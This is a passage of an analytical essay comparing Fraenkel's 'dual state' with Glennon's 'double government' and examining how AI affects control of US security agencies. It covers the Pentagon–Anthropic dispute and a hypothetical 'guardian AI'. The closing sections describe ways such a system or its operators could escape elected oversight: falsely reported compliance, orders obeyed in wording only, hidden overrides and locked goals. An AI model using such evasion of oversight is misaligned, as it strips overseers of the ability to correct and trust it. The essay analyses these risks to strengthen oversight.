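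In September 1936 a court in Württemberg no longer looked for a link to Communism and ruled that the decree covered any danger to public order. It upheld a local official who had insisted that a children's charity leave its property to the Nazi welfare organisation instead of the Protestant mission it had chosen.

The courts also gave up the power to review what the police did. The Prussian Supreme Administrative Court had recently cancelled a police order expelling Roma from a town, because the police could expel a German from his home only on grounds listed in the law, and their reason was not on the list. On 19 March 1936 the court heard the case of a missionary whom a local magistrate had expelled because of the conflict between the regime and the churches. The court ruled against the missionary, although the order was illegal by its reasoning in the Roma case.

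A new law had exempted the Gestapo's "orders and affairs" from review, but a printer's error had changed "and" to "in". The magistrate did not belong to the Gestapo, but the judges decided that he had issued an order in Gestapo affairs and that they could not review it. Less than three weeks earlier, the party newspaper had attacked them as reactionary. Fraenkel wrote that the misprint had destroyed the last vestige of the rule of law in Germany.

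The Roma won because nobody had classed their case as political. The regime's central power was deciding which cases were. Scheuerman (2021), in *Recalling and/or Repressing German Marxism?*, quotes Fraenkel's remark that politics is whatever the political authorities "choose to define as political". The results could be absurd, as when judges could not review the confiscation of a papal encyclical but could hear a complaint about the seizure of six dream books and two sets of fortune-telling cards.

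Ministers could also remove a case that had already reached the courts. In July 1933 the new authorities in Eutin, a northern German town, locked up its former mayor. To be released, he signed an agreement to give up his salary and pay 3,000 marks for damaging the town's reputation, although German law recognised no such debt. The agreement stated that he had signed without pressure. He later sued to undo it, but the interior minister declared that the claim arose from the Nazi revolution and belonged to his ministry, and the courts dropped the case.

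Private people used the same power against each other. A merchant in Wuppertal, whom the regime counted as Aryan, obtained an injunction against a competitor's son for spreading a rumour that the merchant was Jewish. On appeal, the son pointed out that he was an officer of the Nazi artisans' guild. The court decided that spreading the party's philosophy, including its anti-Semitism, was part of his official duty, and that judges could not review it.

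### What remained of ordinary law

Most business disputes never became political. Fraenkel found that courts still enforced contracts, protected private property and policed unfair competition. He followed the sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that capitalism needs predictable law because nobody will invest without some idea of how the courts will rule. Fraenkel, a Marxist, thought the regime had struck a bargain with big business. Business got reliable law and the destruction of the unions, and in return it accepted arbitrary rule in politics.

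This protection depended on the regime's goodwill. Jewish business owners kept some of it while the regime still wanted them in the economy, and lost it when that changed. *Review of “The Dual State”* (Guradze, 1942) notes that the supreme court had declared Jews "legally dead" as early as 1936. Fraenkel therefore refused to equate the normative state with the rule of law. Under the rule of law, he wrote, courts control the executive in the interest of legality, whereas in Nazi Germany the police controlled the courts.

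Fraenkel compared his later work as a lawyer to that of a railway switchman. He tried to steer clients into the normative state, where a judge might send them to prison, and away from the prerogative state, where the Gestapo might send them to a concentration camp.

### Was the dual state stable?

Franz Neumann, Fraenkel's friend and former law partner, denied that Nazi Germany had any realm of law left. In *Behemoth*, his study of the regime, he saw only thousands of technical rules, and he thought large companies no longer needed general laws because they could bargain with the state directly. Scheuerman thinks the two men were closer than this suggests, since Fraenkel's normative state amounted to little more than Neumann's technical rules. Fraenkel's evidence also stops before the war, while Neumann's runs into it. In 1960 Fraenkel conceded that the prerogative state had "metastasized"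 during the war.

This concession weakens his original claim. In 1941 he had argued that the dual state was not temporary, because a nation of 80 million people could not function without rules. The war suggests that the dual state was unstable, at least under a government that wanted total mobilisation.

Evidence from Fraenkel's own field, labour law, supports this. Eden, in *Fraenkels "Doppelstaat" als Rechtsgeschichte*, traced how the boundary between the two states kept moving. The state gradually took over relations that employers and workers had once settled by private agreement, and the Gestapo and the officials who regulated employment built a growing system of "corrective labour camps". By the end the courts no longer checked the authorities but took direction from them. On this account, the normative state gave little protection even to people whose cases stayed inside it. The case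 of Fraenkel's missionary also supports this, because the judges gave in before anyone overruled them.

Scholars also disagree about what to take from the book today. Meierhenrich, in *The remnants of the Rechtsstaat*, treats it as an ethnography of Nazi law and values it as a guide to other authoritarian regimes in which some courts still work. (*Rechtsstaat* is the German term for a state under the rule of law.) Scheuerman objects that Meierhenrich plays down Fraenkel's Marxism, and that Fraenkel would not have called the normative state a remnant of the rule of law. The book's economic argument has held up least well. Guradze complained in 1942 that the regime's victims came from every class, and Morris (2020), in *Legal Sabotage*, calls the argument dated. But Fraenkel's account of how cases left the courts, which is the part relevant to Glennon, does not depend on the economic argument.

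### Who escapes whom

In Fraenkel's account of Nazi Germany, Hitler and the people he authorised held unchecked power. The Gestapo was terrifying because it carried out the leadership's wishes without legal limits, and nothing in the account suggests that it made policy behind Hitler's back. In Glennon's account of the United States, the officials of the Trumanite network hold the power that elected leaders seem to have. Glennon's theory would therefore class a Gestapo lawyer as a loyal servant, and Fraenkel's would not treat an American general as a threat for talking a president out of a lawful order.

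A dual state therefore bypasses the law, while a double government bypasses elections and can do so legally, since Congress passes the statutes that officials want and judges dismiss most of the lawsuits. A country could have one without the other. If agencies obeyed every statute but ignored every new president, the country would have a double government with no prerogative state. A president who overruled the agencies and defied the courts would be ending a double government and starting a dual state.

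NSA surveillance has at times resembled each model. Fraenkel would have recognised Bush's secret order of 2001, which set aside a statute, as a prerogative act. The FISC's approval of much the same internet collection in 2004 is closer to Glennon's picture, in which the programme continues with an official institution's approval.

The two theories come closest in their accounts of the courts. Germany's supreme court refused to review some decisions "on account of their political character", which sounds much like the political question doctrine that American judges use to avoid disputes over war. But American judges decide whether the doctrine applies, and sometimes refuse to apply it, as Judge Trenga did in the no-fly list case. In Germany, a minister could take a case away from the court, and the Gestapo could cancel the result.

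The two theories also differ in what the public is deceived about. In Glennon's account, voters wrongly suppose that the elections and inaugurations they see settle security policy. Fraenkel's Germans saw working courts that really did settle most disputes, but the regime hid its power to undo any judgment it disliked. Fraenkel wrote that the dual state "lives by veiling its true nature". In 1938 the supreme court upheld the conviction of a Protestant minister who had prayed aloud for a social worker, saying that she was still in custody "although the court had decided in her favor". The judges held that he had endangered the peace by suggesting that the state acted arbitrarily.

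This suggests testing for a double government by whether policy changes when voters choose a leader who wants to change it, and for a dual state by whether people who win in court against the government get what the judge ordered.

The remedies for the two problems also conflict. Job protections, independent inspectors and professional lawyers guard against a dual state by making it harder for a leader to escape the law. Critics of the bureaucracy who follow Glennon can point out that the same protections make officials harder for an elected leader to control.

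### How "dual state" came to mean a hidden bureaucracy

The phrase "dual state" changed its meaning after the war. Ola Tunander, the scholar based in Norway from whom Peter Dale Scott took the term "deep state", traces the change to Hans Morgenthau, a German-born theorist of international relations. In a 1955 essay on the State Department, reprinted in 1962 as "The Corruption of Patriotism", Morgenthau wrote that a security hierarchy could "exert an effective veto" over the decisions of the regular government. He was referring to the power of the department's security officers, who were then investigating American diplomats for disloyalty.

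Morgenthau's version is closer to Glennon's than to Fraenkel's, because in it officials hold a veto over the lawful decision-makers. But a veto is narrower than what Glennon describes, since officials who can end a diplomat's career can frighten him out of a policy without having one of their own.

Tunander goes much further in his chapter of *The Dual State* (Wilson, 2012), a collection of essays that borrows Fraenkel's title. He describes a hidden "security state" in Western countries that can veto democratic governments and answers to the United States. He says the term is his own, and acknowledges that the Nazi dual state was out in the open, while the one he describes is secret. In *Securitization, Dual State and US-European Geopolitical Divide* (2004), he had already credited Morgenthau with describing this duality and claimed that terrorism was now a means of building a world order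 under American protection.

Morgenthau's remark cannot support such large claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Tunander shows that several Turkish leaders spoke openly of a deep state in their country, which is useful evidence. For a 1970 coup attempt in Italy, he relies partly on a plotter who said in 2006 that a CIA contact had given him the "green light". He reports that sources disagree on whether a CIA officer or President Nixon called it off. Such stories show that plotters existed, but not that a single hidden state directed them.

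Fraenkel would also have found it odd that Wilson's introduction takes Carl Schmitt as its main theorist of the dual state. Schmitt, who wrote that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, was the leading jurist to defend the Nazi regime, and Fraenkel spent much of his career arguing against him.

### Is the United States becoming a dual state?

In 2025 American writers returned to Fraenkel's original meaning. Huq (2025), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in The Atlantic article *A Warning Out of Time* that Trump was trying to "cleave off a domain in which the law does not apply". Huq expected the courts to stay open for ordinary business, so that company directors who had paid for Trump's inauguration would notice little change. In *The Way Trump’s America Most Closely Resembles 1930s Germany*, an interview with Huq, Lithwick observed that courts still enforced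 contracts and settled divorces for most Americans, while immigration raids and pressure on law firms happened out of their sight.

The idea spread quickly. In October 2025 the journalist Pema Levy applied it to the Supreme Court in a Mother Jones article, *The "Dual State" Theory Was Invented to Describe Nazis*. *Justice Jackson and the Dual State* (2025), a discussion forum post, noted that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson had discussed it in a dissent. *The dual state (1938)* (2025), a blog essay, drew close parallels with rule by presidential decree and the growth of loosely regulated homeland security police. After the air assault on Iran, The Forward (2026) asked whether a democracy could drift into a dual system without fully realising it, while insisting that America in 2026 was not Nazi Germany. The Iran war is weak evidence of such a drift, because Obama also went to war in Libya without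 Congress's approval.

A March 2025 statement by White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt comes closer to Fraenkel's mechanism. She said that federal courts had no jurisdiction over the president's conduct of foreign affairs. Scheuerman reports this in *Trump 2.0 as ‘Dual State’?* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) and adds that the administration had sidelined court rulings and sometimes ignored them. It had also claimed the power to deny legal protections to immigrants by designating them terrorists, so the rules that apply to them depend on the government's label, as in Germany.

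Even so, Scheuerman doubts that the theory fits well, partly because it may be too broad. The political theorist Judith Shklar thought the United States itself was a dual state until the Civil War, and in some ways afterwards, because it denied Black Americans the law's protection. If so, calling Trump's government a dual state does not show what is new about it. The theory also predicts stable law for business, but Trump imposed and withdrew tariffs at will under emergency statutes, leaving many firms unable to plan. Scheuerman thought Neumann might be the better guide, because large companies were lining up for individual favours instead of defending general rules.

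The German historian Michael Wildt raised a further difficulty in *Die Transformation des Ausnahmezustands* (2007). He described Guantánamo as an attempt to create a sector without law inside a democracy. But he argued that a democracy can bring such a sector back under the law, whereas Fraenkel had seen movement only away from it. The record at Guantánamo partly supports Wildt, since the prisoners won access to judges, but few left because a judge had ordered it.

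The midterm elections of November 2026 are a larger difference from Germany. The Nazis used the 1933 decree to suppress their opponents, while Trump's opponents won both houses of Congress. The evidence from the courts is more mixed. The inspectors general whom Trump fired won their case but gained almost nothing, which is the pattern Fraenkel noticed in 1936. But the judge chose the remedy herself, and no police force took it away.

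The two theories may also be connected in a way that neither author explored. For decades American judges declined to examine security programmes, mostly at the request of agencies that wanted to protect their work. A president who wants to act outside the law inherits those precedents. If he describes a deportation, a dismissal or a boat strike as a matter of national security, judges can use them to turn the case away.

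## Does artificial intelligence strengthen the agencies or the elected leaders?

Artificial intelligence has so far strengthened the executive branch against Congress and the courts, and inside that branch it has mostly served the president and his appointees. The evidence is thin, because the agencies have used current systems for only a few years and most of that work is secret. The American law professor Ashley Deeks, who had found Glennon's theory only partly correct, argues in *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) that AI will make the agencies' decisions harder to oversee. Alan Rozenshtein, also an American law professor, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) that it could instead let a president direct the whole bureaucracy in detail.

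### What the agencies use it for

The best-known military system is the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to find targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty soldiers using it performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time.

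Agencies also use language models, which read and write text. Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Rozenshtein adds that the FBI uses algorithms to rank thousands of tips a day.

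If twenty people can do the targeting work of two thousand, a president who wants to use more force than his officials do needs even fewer of them to cooperate. There would also be fewer people to object or leak, and the surveillance reforms of 1978 and 2015 both followed leaks.

### Deeks and the two boxes

Deeks, who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, starts from the paradox that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and among the least open to the public. Secrecy is the outer black box, and the AI system is the inner one. The system learns its rules from data, so even its designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

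If an agency uses an AI system to choose whom to monitor, a congressional committee with security clearances can still read the file. In the past, the file would have contained an analyst's reasons, which members could question. Now it may contain only a score, and the analyst can testify that the system did well in tests but can't explain why it chose a particular person.

The same problem would weaken the FISC, which has depended on the government to report its own violations. Officials cannot report that a system has broken the court's rules if they cannot detect the violation. Patel (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare, thought it amply demonstrated its thesis.

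One objection is that human officials are opaque too. Officials hid who had decided not to call the events in Egypt a coup without any help from AI. An AI system, unlike a general, can also be tested on thousands of cases. The Pentagon and its suppliers test each new version of Claude before use by comparing its answers with people's. But the agency holds the results, so testing makes the system less opaque to officials and not to Congress, unless Congress knows what to ask for.

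Opaque AI systems could also reduce officials' influence. In Glennon's account, officials are powerful because they understand questions that presidents do not, and they lose part of that advantage when they cannot explain a system's recommendation. But they still choose the system and the data, and decide how confident the system must be before anyone acts on its answer.

### Rozenshtein and the president's copy

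Rozenshtein once worked as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, and jokes that this made him a "card-carrying member" of the deep state. He came away thinking that the federal bureaucracy is very hard to govern. He describes five ways in which AI could concentrate power in the White House. It could:

- create emergencies that never quite end
- let the government enforce every law against everyone
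- flood the public with official messages
- hide security operations inside Deeks's double black box
- give the president control over his own staff

The fifth is the one that bears on Glennon's thesis. Presidents have time to form views on perhaps twenty or thirty major issues, and nearly three million federal employees decide the rest. Career officials can delay an order or misread it, and often they don't know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks this practical obstacle has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

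AI could remove the obstacle in two steps. The first is to read what the staff write. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used a language model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Rozenshtein argues that the same software could search every memo for signs of disloyalty. The second step is to train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it can predict his opinion on matters he has never considered, then check every recommendation against its predictions. The president could occasionally review a few of the results to keep the model accurate.

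In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would raise E, the president's chance of knowing enough to choose. If software raised E from 0.1 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the agency's share of decisions would fall from 81% to 45%. But if only the agency had the software, and its own chance of knowing enough rose from 0.9 to 0.99, its share would rise from 81% to 89%.

With AI, a president would also lose less by replacing experts with loyalists. In the earlier example, a knowledgeable career official served the president better than a loyal newcomer who knew enough only 40% of the time. The newcomer becomes the better choice after knowing enough more than about 47% of the time. Even if AI made the career official's knowledge perfect, that threshold would rise only to about 53%. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) goes further and predicts that AI will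 eventually take over the work of federal staff.

A model that predicts what a president wants cannot establish which policy will achieve it, and the facts needed to judge that still come from the agencies. His recorded opinions may also be a poor guide to his later wishes. A model trained on Trump's 2024 call to "KILL FISA" would have marked memos in favour of renewing Section 702 as contrary to his wishes, although his administration later wanted renewal. Showing him the conflict would have fixed this, but somebody has to choose which conflicts a president sees, and that person would have much of the power that Romer and Rosenthal attribute to whoever writes the proposals.

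The claim that AI could help elected leaders by reading agency records is more convincing. With a system that had access to deployment records, Trump might have learned how many troops had stayed in Syria. The officials who kept the number secret could also have kept the records from the system, though hiding data from a system that searches everything is riskier than giving a vague answer at a meeting.

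Rozenshtein's own example of a security operation counts against his thesis that AI increases presidential power. A foreign AI probes the electricity grid overnight. An American system detects it, selects a counterattack under rules that somebody approved in advance, and disrupts the foreign military's networks within three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast. The people who wrote the rules made the decision, and if they were career officials, the example supports Glennon's thesis instead. A president could avoid this by choosing the rules herself, from real alternatives, before any attack.

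The two professors disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Deeks is mainly concerned with whether outsiders can check the executive branch, while Rozenshtein's fifth point is about who is in command within it. Both could be right, in which case AI would give the president close control of agencies that nobody else can see into. Rozenshtein's proposed remedies include an inspector general for AI, more technical staff for Congress and a requirement that Congress approve the most capable systems before agencies use them. He admits that a president could veto such laws. He also suggests that the slowness and independence of officials may help protect the country from tyranny.

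### Do people follow the machine's advice?

Both arguments assume that officials will do what the software recommends. If they often overrule it, the president's model will not control them and the system's hidden reasoning will matter less. Researchers call excessive trust in such advice automation bias and excessive distrust algorithm aversion, and both have led to deaths. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile's automatic identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its reading and shot the aircraft down.

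In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each had to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received the opinion of either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, but they made the advice right or wrong at random, whoever gave it.

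People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice should contradict a respondent about half the time, so they probably switched in up to 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested machine, but preferred the machine when both were still in training. Among those advised by AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people who knew a moderate amount and 16% for those who knew most, so moderate knowledge seems to produce the most trust. The switching rate alone does not measure bias, because it is sensible to switch to a correct answer.

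The newer study tested people closer to real officers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. The researchers suggest that military training helps but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the comparison group had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used modern chatbots.

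This is mildly reassuring about junior officers taught to question a machine. Neither experiment included generals, intelligence analysts or presidents, or had people work with one system for months. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, so people may check these systems less as they improve.

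Even when officers check each recommendation, the most important choice may have been made earlier. Early reports claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets that a system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. Elected leaders who want control over such a system need to set the acceptable level of uncertainty themselves.

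### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. According to the German broadcaster DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or in weapons without human involvement.

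The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should decide them. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Three days later, after the company refused again, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the Pentagon formally labelled it a supply chain risk. Congress created that label in 2010 for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

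Within hours, agencies obeyed the order to stop using Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Officials who had hidden troops from one president's team made no visible attempt to keep a tool they were praising. But an order to switch off software is easy to carry out and check, so obeying it is weak evidence that agencies would obey harder orders.

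The decision also went against the department's specialists. Its security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department had identified no supply chain risk before March 2026. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, completed the four-page memorandum justifying the decision after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. On the evidence so far, appointees made this policy with very little input from career officials.

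Trump had written of Anthropic that the government would "not do business with them again". By 17 April senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei on Mythos, the company's new model with uses in cybersecurity, and news reports said that the NSA had begun using it. Glennon might see an agency getting the tool it wanted in spite of the president. But the White House took part in the talks, so its officials may have changed their minds once they saw what the model could do. Knowing whether the NSA or the White House asked first would help decide between these explanations.

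The courts split over the government's actions against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label under a different law, two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it was reasonable to worry about restricted models shutting down during military operations.

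Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who was also in the majority, calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. This supports Deeks, though perhaps not in the way she expected, because the judges treated the system's opacity as a reason to trust the Secretary of Defense. But their deference helped an appointee rather than the career staff. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

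### Could control pass to the companies?

Hegseth complained that "unelected tech executives" were trying to control the armed forces, much like Glennon's complaint about unelected officials. Michael said that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product that operations depend on.

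The company had less power than this suggests. Its rules for the Pentagon were only contract terms. It could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model it had delivered.

A company has more influence when it trains the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. The agency could see those refusals, but training could also shape a model's advice in ways that neither the agency nor the president would notice. Deeks's inner box would then hide the company's choices as well as the agency's.

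An AI company can hold out against the government only while its model is much better than the alternatives. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, Scientific American reported. The government's return to Anthropic for Mythos suggests that a model is sometimes that much better. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

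The phrase "any lawful use" also does not specify who decides what is lawful. In 2001 a secret memorandum settled that question, and courts have seldom ruled on security programmes since. Anthropic's two restrictions would have limited the agencies where Congress had not. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, and another company could drop the same restrictions to win a contract.

### What Congress has been told

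The 2010 law requires the Secretary of Defense to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available before excluding a supplier, and to explain the risk and his reasons to congressional committees. Hegseth's letters notified the committees but did not give the required explanation. Neither the letters nor anything else in the record showed which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

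The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress a larger role on paper. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command. A new combatant command needs Congress's authorisation. But in a memorandum of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

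In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this improves the Pentagon's fallback. If Congress refuses, Hegseth can still use his existing powers to build a weaker version of the command, which leaves Congress with less bargaining power. The memorandum sets a deadline of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's powers, three days before the new Democratic majorities take their seats. The deadline for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command is 7 January.

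The push for the command comes from the top. Its organiser, Owen West, is a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who reports directly to Hegseth, and the plan takes programmes away from the officers who run them. Glennon would expect the command to side with the agencies rather than elected leaders once it exists. It will have its own career paths for robotics specialists and probably its own budget, and if a president wants to shrink it in 2029, its officers may defend it as the CIA and the NSA have defended their programmes. Congress would have more influence over the command now than later, because the command will need money for drones it has not yet bought.

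## Could elected leaders steer a guardian AI run by the security agencies?

Elected leaders could steer a guardian AI only if they could find out for themselves what it was doing and kept the power to change it. Without both, the officials who ran it would have more real authority than any security agency has had. A guardian AI would be a very capable AI system with the standing task of protecting humanity from catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. No such system exists, so people can judge the idea only from the record of human agencies and from models with invented numbers.

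### Where the idea comes from

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) that technology was making it ever cheaper for a small group to cause enormous destruction, and that governments were too slow to keep up. Because nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly, he suggested building one only somewhat more intelligent than people and connecting it to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. This "AI Nanny" would hold back dangerous technology while researchers worked on how to keep a superhuman AI friendly, and would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a nanny that would hold back runaway machine intelligence permanently.

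Goertzel wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies, and he defended the nanny, like government, as something odious that people may need. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, a summary of the idea on a discussion site, records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who thought that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. If so, nobody could build the nanny much sooner than the superintelligence it was supposed to give people more time to build.

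In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar system for policing. He imagined a discovery that would let almost anyone destroy a city. If even one person in a million wanted to, civilisation could survive only if the police stopped nearly all of them beforehand. He sketched a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what each person is doing and passes suspicious footage to human "freedom officers", who can send the police or a drone. He estimated that at about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

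Bostrom thought there were weighty arguments for and against building the panopticon, and he gave no verdict. One argument against it was that a powerful institution far removed from the people it governs may drift from the public interest. But he also pointed out that a warning might come only hours or days before an attack, so the surveillance would have to exist in advance, perhaps on standby. Glennon regards emergencies as the main source of officials' power, and a guardian AI would put the country in a permanent state of emergency.

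Either proposal could put the security agencies in charge. Goertzel thought a nanny would require either cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party installing it without asking anyone else. Bostrom wrote that his argument was consistent with one dominant superpower imposing the necessary controls on the rest of the world. The agencies already have the intercepted data, cleared staff and habit of secrecy that such a system would need.

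### A president's order

Suppose an American security agency has run a guardian for ten years. It searches everybody's messages and purchases for signs that someone is making a biological weapon. A new president has promised voters that it will monitor only people who buy or handle certain laboratory materials, and she signs the order on her first day. Officials could hold real authority over the result at five points:

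- writing the guardian's goals
- briefing the president
- drafting her options
- carrying out the change and reporting on it
- controlling who may alter the system at all

If a new president orders a guardian AI to stop using certain data, whether her order conflicts with the system's purpose depends on how its goals were worded a decade earlier. If the people who wrote the goals told the guardian to prevent biological attacks by any means that work, her order makes it worse at its job, and the operators can truthfully tell her so. If they told it to prevent attacks using only the data that elected leaders allow, her order just sets a new limit.

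To protect the public, Goertzel gave his AI nanny a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them. This would be little use to a president who had won 52% of the vote, which is not a strong majority. Even in the July 2013 poll that Glennon cites, taken soon after Snowden's leaks, fewer than half of Americans worried mainly that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far, so a guardian with Goertzel's rule could have kept collecting their phone records. The operators would probably also be the ones estimating what the public would think of a secret programme if it knew.

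The goals must also specify how much suspicion is enough to flag someone. Suppose that 300 people in a country of 300 million are preparing an attack, and that the guardian detects all of them. If it also flags one innocent person in 1,000, it will flag 300,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom imagined that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public might strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To meet that ratio, the guardian could flag only one innocent person in 10,000. Choosing between these rates is a political decision, but the operators could treat the rate as a technical setting and change it in an afternoon.

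Agency officials brief the president before the order takes effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agency decides a share (1 − E)e of the questions, where E is the probability that the president is informed and e is the probability that the agency is. Suppose the agency knows almost everything about the guardian, so e = 0.99, and the president knows almost nothing, so E = 0.01. The agency then decides 98% of the questions, although she has the final say on all of them. If she has her own AI adviser that can study the guardian's records, and this raises E to 0.6, the agency's share falls to 40%.

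An adviser helps an elected leader much more when the operators' goals are far from hers. Let *a* again be the value to her of the operators' choice, when her own choice is worth 1. If *a* is 0.9, the adviser raises her expected value from 0.89 to 0.96. If *a* is 0.2, the adviser raises it from 0.21 to 0.68.

These figures assume favorable conditions for the adviser. They apply to general rules, since a guardian might make millions of individual decisions a day and no president could study most of them. The adviser also needs the guardian's records, and if the operators withhold the necessary ones on half the questions, E falls to about 0.3 and the operators' share rises back to 69%. If one company built both systems, the adviser may miss the same things as the guardian.

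The operators will probably tell the president that the guardian has stopped, say, fourteen attacks. Officials greatly overstated similar claims for the phone-records programme. Because the guardian is software, she can check the claim in a way she couldn't with a human agency. Her adviser can rerun the guardian on the records of those fourteen cases, using only the data her order would allow. If it still detects thirteen, the wider surveillance added one case. If it detects two, she may decide that she made her promise without knowing the facts, and breaking it would then be no evidence of double government.

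When an elected leader orders a change to the guardian and asks how to carry it out, operators who oppose the change could offer her three choices: leave the guardian alone, cut its monitoring by 5%, or switch it off. The choices General McChrystal offered for Afghanistan in 2009 followed a similar pattern. A guardian could run at many settings between full monitoring and none, but only people who know the design can say which are safe. An adviser with access to the design could draft an alternative. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, the operators would then offer something closer to what she wants even if she never used the alternative, because they would know that she could.

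If an elected leader insists on a change to the guardian's monitoring, the agency may falsely report that it has complied, as officials misreported troop counts in Syria. The operators could also follow the wording of her order and keep most of what she wanted to end. For example, they might delete the stored messages but keep the software trained on them, or count a message as monitored only when a person reads it. Sending test messages about forbidden subjects and waiting for the police would not expose this, because the guardian could read the messages without the operators acting on them. She would need inspectors who could see which data enters the machines.

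Her order also depends on somebody being able to alter the guardian. Goertzel wanted his AI nanny to have a strong inhibition against modifying its goals, so that they would not drift. It would be open to suggestions that it was misinterpreting those goals, but this president thinks the goals themselves are wrong. A 200-year lock would last for fifty presidential terms. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny started and could not undo it, and he replied only "Oops."

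If the goals were locked in this way, the people who wrote them would have the final say, even after they had retired or died, and neither the president nor the operators could overrule them. Glennon's network, by contrast, is made up of living people, some of whom a president can fire. If a few engineers could still change the goals, they could refuse the president's order, and firing them would not help if nobody else understood the system.

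The builders might also hide an override that made the guardian obey only them. Goertzel thought they would be afraid to, because someone might suspect it existed, then capture and torture them for the password. His better suggestion was to develop the guardian through an open, international and democratic process. Security agencies would resist this, because a public design would show attackers how to avoid detection.

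### An AI with no career to protect

Glennon attributes threat inflation to incentives that an AI need not have, since a guardian AI has no career, salary or budget to defend. Goertzel similarly argued that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy.

In the earlier formula, Δp × L > s × C, the guardian's L (what it would lose after an attack) is zero, so fear of blame cannot influence it.

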